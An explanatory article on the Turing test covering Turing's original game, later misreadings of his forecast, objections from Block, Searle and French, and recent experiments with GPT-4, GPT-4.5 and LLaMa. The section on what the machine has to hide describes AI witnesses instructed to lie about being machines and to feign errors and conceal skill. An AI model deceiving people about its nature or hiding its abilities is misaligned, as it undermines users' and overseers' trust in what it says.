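# The Turing test, and whether a machine that beats every human at it would mark a milestone

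## What did Turing propose, and which versions of the test are in use?

The Turing test compares a machine with a person through conversation alone. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen human or machine and has to decide which it is. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, when few digital computers existed, and called it the imitation game.

For about seventy years, machines did badly at the Turing test. Since 2025, experimenters have reported that judges pick some large language models (programs that produce text after training on enormous amounts of it) as the human more often than they pick the real person in the same game. This has led to a proposal to treat the day a machine scores higher than any human would as a milestone on the way to a technological singularity, a point after which humans can no longer predict or control technological change.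 The usual route to a singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Whether a test score has any bearing on this depends on what the score measures, and people use the name "Turing test" for several procedures with different scores and pass marks.

### The party game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaces the question of whether machines can think with a game. He objects that settling the original question by the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll.

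Turing first describes a game with three human players: a man (A), a woman (B) and a judge (C), whom he calls the interrogator. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must work out from their answers to questions which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thinks she will probably do best by telling the truth, but this has limited value because the man can also claim to be the woman. The man and woman type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the judge can't identify them by voice.

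Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as before. He substitutes this question for "Can machines think?"

Under that wording, a machine must fool judges at least as often as a human impostor fools the same kind of judge, so Turing set no fixed percentage. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that judges play 100 rounds with a man and a woman and get 30 wrong. A machine then does as well as the man if judges also get at least 30 rounds in 100 wrong when it plays against a human. If the man had fooled the judges 45 times, the machine would need to fool them at least 45 times.

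Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited the collection *The Essential Turing* (2004), makes this point in his introduction to Turing's paper, against the biographer Andrew Hodges, who had called the man-woman game a red herring. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, follow Copeland. They reviewed earlier experiments and found none that kept to Turing's instructions; the experimenters had measured machines against fixed marks instead. (Temtsin's group works at Copeland's own university, so this is not quite independent support, but Turing's sentence is hard to read in another way.)

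Turing is less clear about whom the machine should imitate. Taken literally, his first description has the machine replace a man who is posing as a woman, and some commentators have concluded that the machine must pose as a woman too. Later, however, he has a man play B, the woman's part in the original game. Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a test of impersonating women, and modern experimenters generally have the machine pose as a person of either sex. The choice matters little, except that by dropping the man-woman game they also dropped Turing's standard of comparison, which was how often interrogators guess wrong in that game.

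The judge may raise any subject, and the machine may give false answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and receives the answer 105621 after about thirty seconds. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he explains later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. He calls the hidden players "witnesses", a term that covers both humans and machines.

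Turing concedes that the game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a calculator would fail at once, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose because it does it differently from a person. He also assumes that a machine will do best by answering as a person naturally would. He admits that another strategy might work better, but he doubts that the effect would be large and doesn't pursue it. However, a machine that resembled people in every respect would only be picked as human as often as they are. To be picked more often, it has to differ from them in some way that judges like.

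### How a forecast became a pass mark

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected this to take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (roughly 125 megabytes), compared with about 165,000 digits in the computer then running at Manchester.

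Turing offers this forecast as a conjecture about the state of engineering around the year 2000. He never makes 70%, or five minutes, a condition for doing well at the game. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also separates the forecast from the criterion. So does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, which treats the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges as adjustable.

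Turing predicted that an average judge would be right at most 70% of the time, and so wrong at least 30% of the time. People have misread this as a rule that a machine passes once it fools 30% of judges. The best-known case came in 2014, at an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which its developers had modelled on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges, and news spread that a machine had passed the Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues attribute that claim to confusing Turing's forecast with a criterion. The result would not have established the forecast either, because nobody can estimate an average judge's chances from one small event.

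Fooling judges 30% of the time is a low bar. In a game with one human and one machine, a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so judges who are right 70% of the time do much better than chance and usually catch the machine. The figure was a bold prediction in 1950 of what fifty years of work might achieve, but it makes no sense as a standard for being indistinguishable from a person. By Turing's own rule, it would be enough only if human impostors fooled judges no more often.

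The five-minute limit has stayed in use longer than the 30% figure. Several recent experiments apply it, although Turing set no duration for the game itself.

### The jury of 1952

Turing also described versions with a single hidden player. His 1950 paper briefly mentions that the game without player B is a viva voce, the oral examination that teachers use to find out whether a student has understood something or learnt it by rote. He gave a fuller account in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite chaired.

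In this version, a jury replaces the lone judge. It questions one witness, which may be a machine pretending to be a man, and decides whether it is a machine. The jury does this "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man as the witness, because otherwise a juror could answer "machine" every time and never be wrong. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing gave no figure.

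Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, which makes the test easier for the machine. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) interprets this choice as a way to tease critics who were certain of human superiority, since an ordinary person ought to see so great a difference. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports other rules he gave on air. Jurors could ask anything, and the machine could use all sorts of tricks, including posing as a foreigner with a poor grasp of the local culture. Goostman's developers did something similar sixty years later.

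Proudfoot also reports that Turing expected it to be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The fifty-year forecast in his 1950 paper was for something much easier than answering any question a jury could devise. The machine only had to leave an average judge with a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Turing may have changed his mind, but the two forecasts are compatible, because the 1950 one did not predict that a machine would pass.

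### The tests in use today

Nearly all the machines that now take the test are large language models. Engineers train such a model on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. By default, it tends to write like a helpful assistant, which makes it easier to identify as a machine. Experimenters therefore often begin with a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person. In one experiment that Temtsin and colleagues describe, the persona was a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The same model can score very differently with and without such a prompt, so a score applies to the model and prompt together.

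Researchers run the test in two main forms. In a **two-party test**, which descends from the 1952 jury, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. The score is the **judged-human rate**, the share of conversations in which judges call a given witness human. In *Human or Not?*, an online game of two-minute chats with some 1.5 million players, Wellyanto and colleagues report that players correctly identified bots in 60% of their chats with them, so the bots' judged-human rate was about 40%.

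Such a number means little on its own, because it depends on both how human the machine seems and how ready the judges are to call anyone human. The three invented panels of judges below each hold as many conversations with people as with machines, and each panel gives the machine the same score.

| Panel | Machine called human | People called human | Verdicts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
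| Can often tell | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Cannot tell | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gets it backwards | 50% | 30% | 40% |

If a machine is judged human at rate *m* and real people at rate *h*, and judges meet equal numbers of each, the share of correct verdicts is ½ + (*h* − *m*)/2. Only the gap between the two rates matters, so 50% has no special standing for the machine's rate. A very suspicious panel that cannot tell people from machines might judge both human 20% of the time, and a trusting one 90%, but the machine has matched people in either case. In an experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, their best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was judged human 49.7% of the time. It did not match real people, who were judged human 66% of the time. At those rates, judges who met equal numbers of each would be right about 58% of the time.

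In a **three-party test**, the form closest to Turing's original, the judge talks to two witnesses, one human and one machine, and must say which is the human. A witness's score is its **win rate**, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. If judges pick the machine in 90 of 200 games, its win rate is 45% and its human opponents' is 55%.

Here 50% is a meaningful benchmark, because it is the win rate a perfect imitation would get. The judge must call exactly one witness human, so a general habit of suspicion or trust affects both witnesses equally and cancels out. If nothing in the conversations separates the two, the judge can only guess, and the guesses will split evenly in the long run as long as the experimenters shuffle which witness appears where.

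Jones and Bergen later reported a 73% win rate for GPT-4.5, a newer OpenAI model, with a persona prompt. A rate that far above 50% means the judges were not guessing. Something in the conversations distinguished the machines from the people, but the judges misread it, and anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time.

Small experiments provide little evidence about any of this. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a variant in which a language model impersonated one of the researchers, with judges who knew that person. The judges picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. Random guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with a perfect imitation and also with one that acquaintances detect most of the time. A machine's win rate also depends on how well its human opponent performs.

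As Temtsin and colleagues complain, Turing did not set the 50% mark. If judges beat chance at telling men from women, his mark is below 50%, and a machine with a 40% win rate could pass his test but fail the modern one. Temtsin's group applied his rule by running the man-woman game alongside the machine one, with no time limit on either. Most researchers have preferred 50% because it is easy to interpret and needs no second experiment. They have also kept a time limit, which is more restrictive in a three-party test because a judge with five minutes has only about two and a half for each witness.

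## What does the test measure?

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, but he said little about what to conclude when a machine plays it well. Some readers treat success as the definition of thinking, others as evidence of it. A few hold that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it. Many critics think passing the test mainly shows how easily a machine can fool people.

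### Definition or evidence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a popular reading of Turing on which "being intelligent" just means passing the test. ("Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.) This reading would settle arguments about machine minds without a theory of what a mind is, but Block points out that it also makes the test infallible by definition. Nobody could ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether an intelligent machine had failed for some irrelevant reason.

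A defender of the test can repair its definition of intelligence. In the version Block thinks hardest to refute, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A machine can then fail the test through bad luck, or because it has some reason to act stupid, and still count as intelligent. This version also needs no judge. Block distrusts judges because they might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style or accept a mindless one because it is well engineered.

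Turing probably didn't intend the test as a definition of thinking. In his 1950 paper, he allowed that a machine might think and still lose the game. In a 1952 broadcast, he said that whether a machine could pass was a different question from whether machines think, though close enough for the discussion. If passing defined thinking, the two questions would be identical.

The philosopher James Moor treats a pass as inductive evidence that a machine thinks, which supports that conclusion without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a machine that passes, but is later found to have been operated by a person by remote control. We would then withdraw our verdict that the machine thinks, which would make no sense if passing the test were the definition of thinking.

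How strong is the evidence? By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence (Bayes' theorem),

odds that it thinks, after a pass = odds before × (chance that a thinking machine passes ÷ chance that an unthinking machine passes).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thinking machine would pass the test 90% of the time and an unthinking one 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the machine thinks by 90, so a sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 100 ends up close to even. But if the test is so easy that unthinking machines pass 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the sceptic's view hardly changes. Much of the disagreement about the test is over how often an unthinking machine would pass.

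The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord has argued that an unthinking machine could pass by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that enough long sessions with different experts can make the chance of a lucky pass as small as anyone likes. If a machine has a one in ten chance of getting through a session by luck, its chance of getting through ten independent sessions is one in ten billion. Adding sessions is less useful against tricks, because a trick that fools one judge will probably fool the next. Catching a trick takes different kinds of judges and questions.

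Keith Gunderson raised another objection in 1964, that the game tests only one ability. He compares Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The usual reply is that conversation can test many abilities, since a judge can ask about arithmetic, politics, the rules of games or anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and bad at everything else. That seems reasonable for a long and searching interrogation, but it is much less convincing for five minutes of small talk, in which the judge may not test any of those abilities.

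Defenders of the evidence view often add that we also judge other people by how they answer us. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay in The New Atlantis, denies this, arguing that we accept any human being as a thinker on sight and that conversation only tells us how well the person thinks. This seems right as a description of our habits, but it doesn't tell us how to judge something for which we have no such habit. We can't tell whether a machine thinks by looking at it, so we have to rely more on its behaviour.

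Turing discussed the objection that the only way to be certain a machine thinks is to be the machine. By that standard nobody could be certain that other people think either, and he remarked that people usually avoid the argument by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected his critics to accept the test sooner than doubt each other's minds. But they could do neither, and argue that a machine shares only their conversation, while other people also share their biology.

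### How much depends on the judge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Diane Proudfoot as the main defender of the view that Turing had a response-dependent concept of intelligence. Colour is the standard example of such a concept. On one common account, a tomato's being red consists in its looking red to normal observers in normal light. If intelligence works like that, the reaction of suitable judges is part of what makes a machine intelligent, rather than a faulty way of detecting something hidden inside it.

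The response-dependent reading has some support in a 1948 paper by Turing, which *Passed the Turing Test* quotes. Turing wrote that the extent to which we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the properties of the thing. But this remark is about when people *regard* something as intelligent, and someone who thought intelligence was wholly internal could agree with it. The philosopher Michael Wheeler argues against the response-dependent reading, and the remark isn't enough to settle the dispute.

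Block objects by asking whether a machine's ability to think could depend on how gullible its interrogators are. A defender can reply that response-dependent concepts specify their observers and conditions. A careless judge's approval doesn't make a machine intelligent, just as blue light doesn't stop a tomato from being red. The reply is fair, but the defender must still say which judges and conditions are normal. Turing said little about this beyond wanting an average judge who was not an expert on machines.

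In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the test "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". His main example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy. Its replies were mostly canned, and when it couldn't handle a question it changed the subject, asked a question of its own or made a joke. Marcus sees the persona prompts used in recent experiments as the same kind of trick.

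The complaint is much older than language models. Block made it in 1981 about ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist with a few simple rules. ELIZA searched each remark for keywords that Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so the remark "My father is afraid of everybody" produced a stock reply about fathers. Other rules turned "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", so the program could rephrase a remark as a question. If it found no keyword, it could return to something the person had said earlier. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private.

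But the secretary wasn't acting as a judge in a Turing test, who knows that a machine may be answering and tries to expose it. Block conceded that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do, but he thought that a more complex but equally mindless program might fool almost any judge.

A Turing test score tells us something about the machine, but it also depends on how gullible the judges are, so Marcus is right that we can't treat it as a measurement of the machine alone. If scores measured only gullibility, the same judges would give every machine the same score, but some machines do far better than others. Marcus himself accepts that today's contestants are better AI systems than the earlier ones. In place of the Turing test, he proposes a comprehension challenge, in which a system watches a television programme and answers questions about it, so evasion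 wouldn't help it.

The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the test along similar lines in 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that it measures how well people can tell their own kind from impostors. They also pointed out that a machine passes when judges find no difference, which may only mean that the judges didn't look hard enough. The encyclopedia's reply is that Turing wanted ordinary judges so that they would miss irrelevant differences. It also suggests letting judges state probabilities, such as 75% that a witness is the machine, to allow for degrees of success. But ordinary judges can miss relevant differences too, and neither reply solves that problem.

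### Block's lookup table

Block's own argument is about what a pass could show even if the judging were perfect. He aims it at the repaired definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
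3. A machine that did nothing except search this list could reply sensibly to whatever a judge typed.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not sufficient for intelligence, and neither is passing the test.

The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine narrows the search to conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out its fourth, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what one particular person would say, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

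Block's argument depends mostly on premise 4. He says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every reply before the conversation began. He compares it to a man, Jones, who seems to be a genius until we learn that he plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block denies that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of every programmed machine belongs to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents helped to produce it. Developers train a language model on text and don't compose its side of each conversation in advance, so his argument doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

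*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes a different step. Block infers from his example that intelligence depends on a machine's inner processes. His critic answers that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Other philosophers reject premise 4, arguing that the machine has some low grade of intelligence because it at least processes information.

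The most damaging reply is that the list would be enormous. Suppose a judge could say only 1,000 different things at each turn, far fewer than a real judge could. After ten turns there would be 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible sequences of remarks, and after 27 turns 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that for a more realistic conversation of 50 exchanges, the list would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

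The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test a memorising machine could pass. His earlier estimate, based on the information capacity of the known universe, was less than a minute. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also accounts for the time information takes to travel within the machine, since a bigger store takes longer to search. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) summarises the result that, by physical law, such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

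This doesn't refute Block, who claimed only that his machine was possible in principle, and one possible counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. But his example has almost no bearing on the evidence view. Anything that keeps up a conversation for five minutes in our universe must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, so lookup tables add nothing to the chance that an unthinking machine passes. Shieber's earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), tried to reconcile the philosophers' verdict that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition with the strong feeling that a real pass would still count for something. Distinguishing definition from evidence largely reconciles the two.

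Shieber's calculation rules out, on physical grounds, only one way of faking intelligence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may be others that take up much less space. ELIZA had about two hundred lines of code, and the calculation doesn't rule out a vastly better program of the same kind.

Turing also cared how a machine arrived at its answers. In a 1951 talk that *Passed the Turing Test* quotes, he said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well in any range of tests, but that this would hardly be adequate proof. He expected such a machine to keep making the same mistake, which would give it away. He was more impressed by machines that learn from experience, but he thought that arranging the experience to produce a planned result was almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

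### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle accepts that a computer might give excellent replies and denies that it would understand them. His argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, runs roughly like this:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could sit in a room, follow a book of rules for matching and copying symbols, and send out written replies that Chinese readers would take for a fluent speaker's.
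2. Neither that person nor anything else in the room would understand the conversation.
3. A computer that runs the same rules as a program does nothing relevant that the person doesn't do.
4. So the computer doesn't understand the conversation either, however good its replies are.

The person in Searle's room closely resembles the human clerk in Turing's paper. Turing explains digital computers by comparing them to this clerk, who follows fixed rules from a book and has no authority to depart from them. Searle gives the clerk a conversation to conduct instead of a calculation.

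Searle's argument applies to every digital computer, not just the one badly designed machine that Block objects to. His rulebook also needn't list whole conversations, so the calculations about lookup tables don't apply to it. The physicist Frank Tipler estimated that someone simulating a brain by hand would have to take down and reshelve over 100 million books in 100 seconds. That makes the room impractical, but Searle asks whether following the rules amounts to understanding, and someone who follows them a billion times too slowly is still following the same rules.

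Most critics attack premise 2. They say that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules and notes might. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, and still not understand Chinese. That persuades only those who assume that a person must be aware of any understanding in his own head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the intuition that the system doesn't understand weakens if the room controls a robot with sensors and keeps revising its rules in response to what they detect. It also mentions an objection to premise 3. If we picture the rulebook as a giant lookup table, real computers work quite differently from the room.

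Geoffrey Jefferson had earlier made a similar demand, that a machine write a sonnet because of thoughts and feelings it actually had. Turing proposed questioning the machine about its poem. He imagines an examiner asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness replying that it wouldn't scan. The witness agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought Jefferson would not dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this. The method is useless against Searle, because he stipulates that the room would answer these questions well too.

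Even if Searle is right that computers can't understand, the test might still be a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that perhaps no computer could ever pass, in which case the test would never wrongly credit a computer with understanding. This defence was easier to hold before language models began to win short versions of the game. Someone who accepts Searle's conclusion now has to say either that these versions are too easy or that the test gives wrong verdicts.

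### French's questions about pianos and teddy bears

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the test is too hard, and hard in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his examples. Is "Flugblogs" a good name for a breakfast cereal? Would "Flugly" suit a teddy bear? Which is better, a pen as a weapon or a grand piano as a wheelbarrow? People have opinions about such things without being able to say where they got them. French calls what lies behind these answers subcognitive, meaning that it works below the level of conscious thought. His argument goes like this:

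1. Human answers to such questions depend on a vast number of associations that people pick up by living in a human body and culture.
2. A judge can find out beforehand how people tend to answer, and then put the same questions to the witnesses.
3. A machine that hasn't lived a human life will lack the associations, so its answers will differ from the human pattern.
4. So only something that has lived as a human could pass a thorough test, and the test detects human-like intelligence, not intelligence in general.

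French also had a more technical version. People recognise a word slightly faster when a related word comes just before it, so a judge who knew the typical recognition times could look for this effect in a witness. According to the encyclopedia, though, Turing separated the players and made them type to exclude such clues, and organisers could tighten the rules if any got through.

The naming questions are harder to exclude, since a judge may ask anything. But human answers vary more than French supposed. One of the encyclopedia entry's writers thinks "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like "fugly". Few judges would think to ask such questions, and a machine that learns might pick up the associations as children do.

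Premise 3 looks weaker now than it did in 1990. When French wrote, programmers still had to supply most of what a machine knew, and nobody could have typed in all those associations. A language model learns from text written by people who had them, and many of these associations affect how people write. A model may still not match human answers on every such question, but it could conceivably acquire the associations without having lived a human life.

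A weaker form of French's conclusion still holds. A judge trying to pick out the human has to look for human traits, many of which have nothing to do with intelligence, such as taste in cereal names. Defenders of the test reply that passing was only meant to be a sufficient condition for intelligence, and that anything with human-like intelligence is intelligent. If they are right, French has shown why we learn little when a machine fails, but not that we learn little when it passes.

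### What the machine has to hide

The two witnesses also have different jobs. The human is there to help the judge, while the machine has to convince the judge that it is human. If the judge asks "Are you a machine?", the human can answer honestly, but the machine has to lie.

A machine that refused to lie, however intelligent, would lose to any judge who asked whether it was a machine and believed the answer. Suppose that half the judges in a three-party test ask this and that the machine always admits what it is. If those judges believe it, its win rate can't exceed 50%, even if all the other judges pick it as the human. A developer could raise that rate by instructing the machine to lie, without making it any better at reasoning or at understanding what people say.

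Honesty doesn't help the human witness much, because the machine can make the same claims. The witness also has to come across as human, and may not know how.

The machine also has to conceal anything it does better than people, such as arithmetic. In Turing's sample addition of 34957 and 70764, the witness's slow answer, 105621, is too small by 100. Adding column by column shows where the missing 100 went:

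- Units: 7 + 4 = 11. Write 1 and carry 1.
- Tens: 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. Write 2 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 9 + 7 + 1 = 17. Write 7 and carry 1.
- Thousands: 4 + 0 + 1 = 5.
- Ten thousands: 3 + 7 = 10.

Anyone who forgets the 1 carried into the hundreds column adds 9 + 7 = 16, writes 6 there and gets 105621. Tired people often make this kind of slip, but a working adding machine doesn't.

Turing doesn't say whether the witness in this exchange is the machine, or whether he included the error on purpose, though it fits his remark about deliberate mistakes. *Passed the Turing Test* connects the error with his view that a machine that learns will be fallible even if nobody coaches it to make mistakes. The New Atlantis essay dismisses the question as useless for telling people from machines, since either could do the sum in thirty seconds, but doesn't mention that the answer is wrong. Both the error and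 the delay would help a machine pass for a person.

The witness also says it never could write poetry when asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and it takes fifteen seconds to find a mate in one at chess. A machine that wrote a decent sonnet in two seconds, added the numbers instantly and found the mate without a pause would have shown more ability, but each answer would have revealed that it was a machine.

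Unlike an exam, the Turing test doesn't always favor a candidate who knows more. More skill helps a machine as long as it is worse than people, because incompetence would expose it. Beyond the human range, the machine has to hide its extra skill or lose games because of it. If two machines gave identical replies in every game, they would get the same score, even if one of them could also prove theorems no human can prove. This matters for any proposal to infer superhuman ability from a Turing test result.

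Turing conceded that a machine might think and still lose the game, but he set this objection aside because it doesn't apply to a machine that plays well. That is a good reason to trust passes more than failures, but not to think that a higher-scoring machine is more capable than a lower-scoring one.

### What a score belongs to

A Turing test result depends on the instructions and the people involved as well as the machine, though it is usually attributed to the machine, as in "GPT-4.5 passed". The persona prompt affects the score, as does whether the instructions allow the machine to lie. A judge who knows how language models tend to write will ask different questions from one who has never used them. The human witness also matters, particularly in a three-party test, where a dull or confused person makes it easier for the machine to pass.

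The result also depends on the length and topic of the conversation. ELIZA-style evasion might work for two exchanges but become obvious after twenty. If the conversation stays on hobbies and the weather, the judge learns nothing about whether the machine can follow an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such variables, including the amount of questioning, the skill of the judge and of the human witness, and the number of sessions. It also notes that Turing never said how much confidence a given level of success should produce.

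A Turing test score depends on the machine, its instructions, the judges, the human witnesses, the time allowed and the topics discussed. Suppose machine X wins 60% of its games against bored volunteers, with judges who mostly chat about films, and machine Y wins 45% against people who badly want to be recognised as human, with judges who have studied language models. These numbers don't show which machine imitates people better. To find out, an experimenter would have to test both with the same kinds of judges and human witnesses, for the same length of time, and with the same freedom to choose the subject. Even then, the result would only compare X and Y under the instructions their developers had given them, and a new prompt could reverse it.

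## Have machines passed, and have they outscored people?

Several language models have won at least half of their three-party games against people, the usual modern criterion for passing the Turing test. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games. All of these models played with a persona prompt, mostly in short games against people who had little reason to care about winning. Most of the evidence comes from one group at the University of California, San Diego, whose first tests had only two parties.

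### Two-party tests, 2023 to 2025

For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public website where volunteers held five-minute conversations with an unseen partner, either a person or a machine. 1,979 people completed 6,845 games, of which the researchers analysed 4,730. They dropped most of the others because the judge had met only machines in the previous three games and might have concluded that nobody else was online. The machine was either the 1960s chatbot ELIZA or one of 45 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differed mainly in their prompts.

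Judges called people human in 66% of games and the best version of GPT-4 human in 49.7%. Other versions of GPT-4 did far worse. The worst scored 6%, though it played only 18 games because the website gave more games to versions that were doing well. ELIZA scored 22%, ahead of every version of GPT-3.5.

The best prompt told GPT-4 to be a young, slightly cheeky person who types short lowercase messages, spells badly, is poor at maths and doesn't try hard to seem human. The bad spelling probably helped. When Jones and Bergen asked for few errors rather than some and left the rest of the prompt alone, judges took the model for human 35% of the time instead of 50%.

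Jones and Bergen then ran a more controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person played one five-minute game. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

GPT-4 passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance, because its rate was not significantly below 50% (its 95% interval ran from 44% to 63%) while ELIZA's was. But the fair comparison in a two-party test is with people, who did significantly better than GPT-4. At these rates, judges who met as many people as machines would be right 56% or 57% of the time. That is only a little better than guessing, but the title's claim that people "cannot distinguish" the two is too strong.

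In the final version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) claimed a pass only "on some interpretations". They also added a live two-party experiment in which undergraduates judged GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to be human 77% of the time, slightly more often than they judged real people to be human (71%).

Machines also outscored people among judges who only read transcripts. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (2025), people and language models read records of Turing tests and decided whether each witness was human. Both kinds of reader judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they judged the real people to be. The readers, who couldn't ask questions, were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations.

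GPT-3.5 scored 14% in 2023 (in 28 games) with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, and 50% a year later with a slightly adapted version of the same prompt. OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime, but the judges had also changed, from people who had chosen to visit a Turing test website to paid research participants, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the rise was due to the model.

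### The three-party test

In March 2025, the San Diego researchers released a preprint about a test closer to Turing's original. The journal PNAS published an extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in May 2026. The researchers ran one experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and then a replication with 158 people from Prolific. They preregistered both experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them after seeing the results.

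Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness. The judge had two conversations at once on a split screen, one with another participant and one with a machine. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. Half the games lasted less than 4.2 minutes. The median length was eight messages, or about four questions and four answers if that figure counts both sides of one conversation.

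Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two kinds of prompt. In the basic prompt, they told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. They also included the instructions given to human participants and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who uses slang. The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier exploratory study. For comparison, they also tested two weaker systems, ELIZA and GPT-4o with only the basic prompt.

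The table combines both groups of participants. The confidence intervals were calculated from the published win and loss counts using Wilson's method, a standard formula for percentages, and treat each game as independent.

| Machine witness | Prompt | Games | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 254 | 73% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 247 | 56% | 50–62% |
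| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 123 | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 141 | 36% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | None | 133 | 23% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 125 | 21% | 15–30% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's lead over people is too large to be luck. It won 69% of its games with the students and 76% with the Prolific group, each significantly above 50%. LLaMa's lead is less clear, because it won 65% of its games with the Prolific group, also significantly above 50%, but only 45% with the students. Jones and Bergen suggest the students may have been harder to fool because they could ask each other about campus life.

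GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona as without it. GPT-4o's low score doesn't show that it is a much worse imitator than GPT-4.5, because the researchers never gave it the persona in this experiment. It had scored 77% with a persona prompt in the two-party test.

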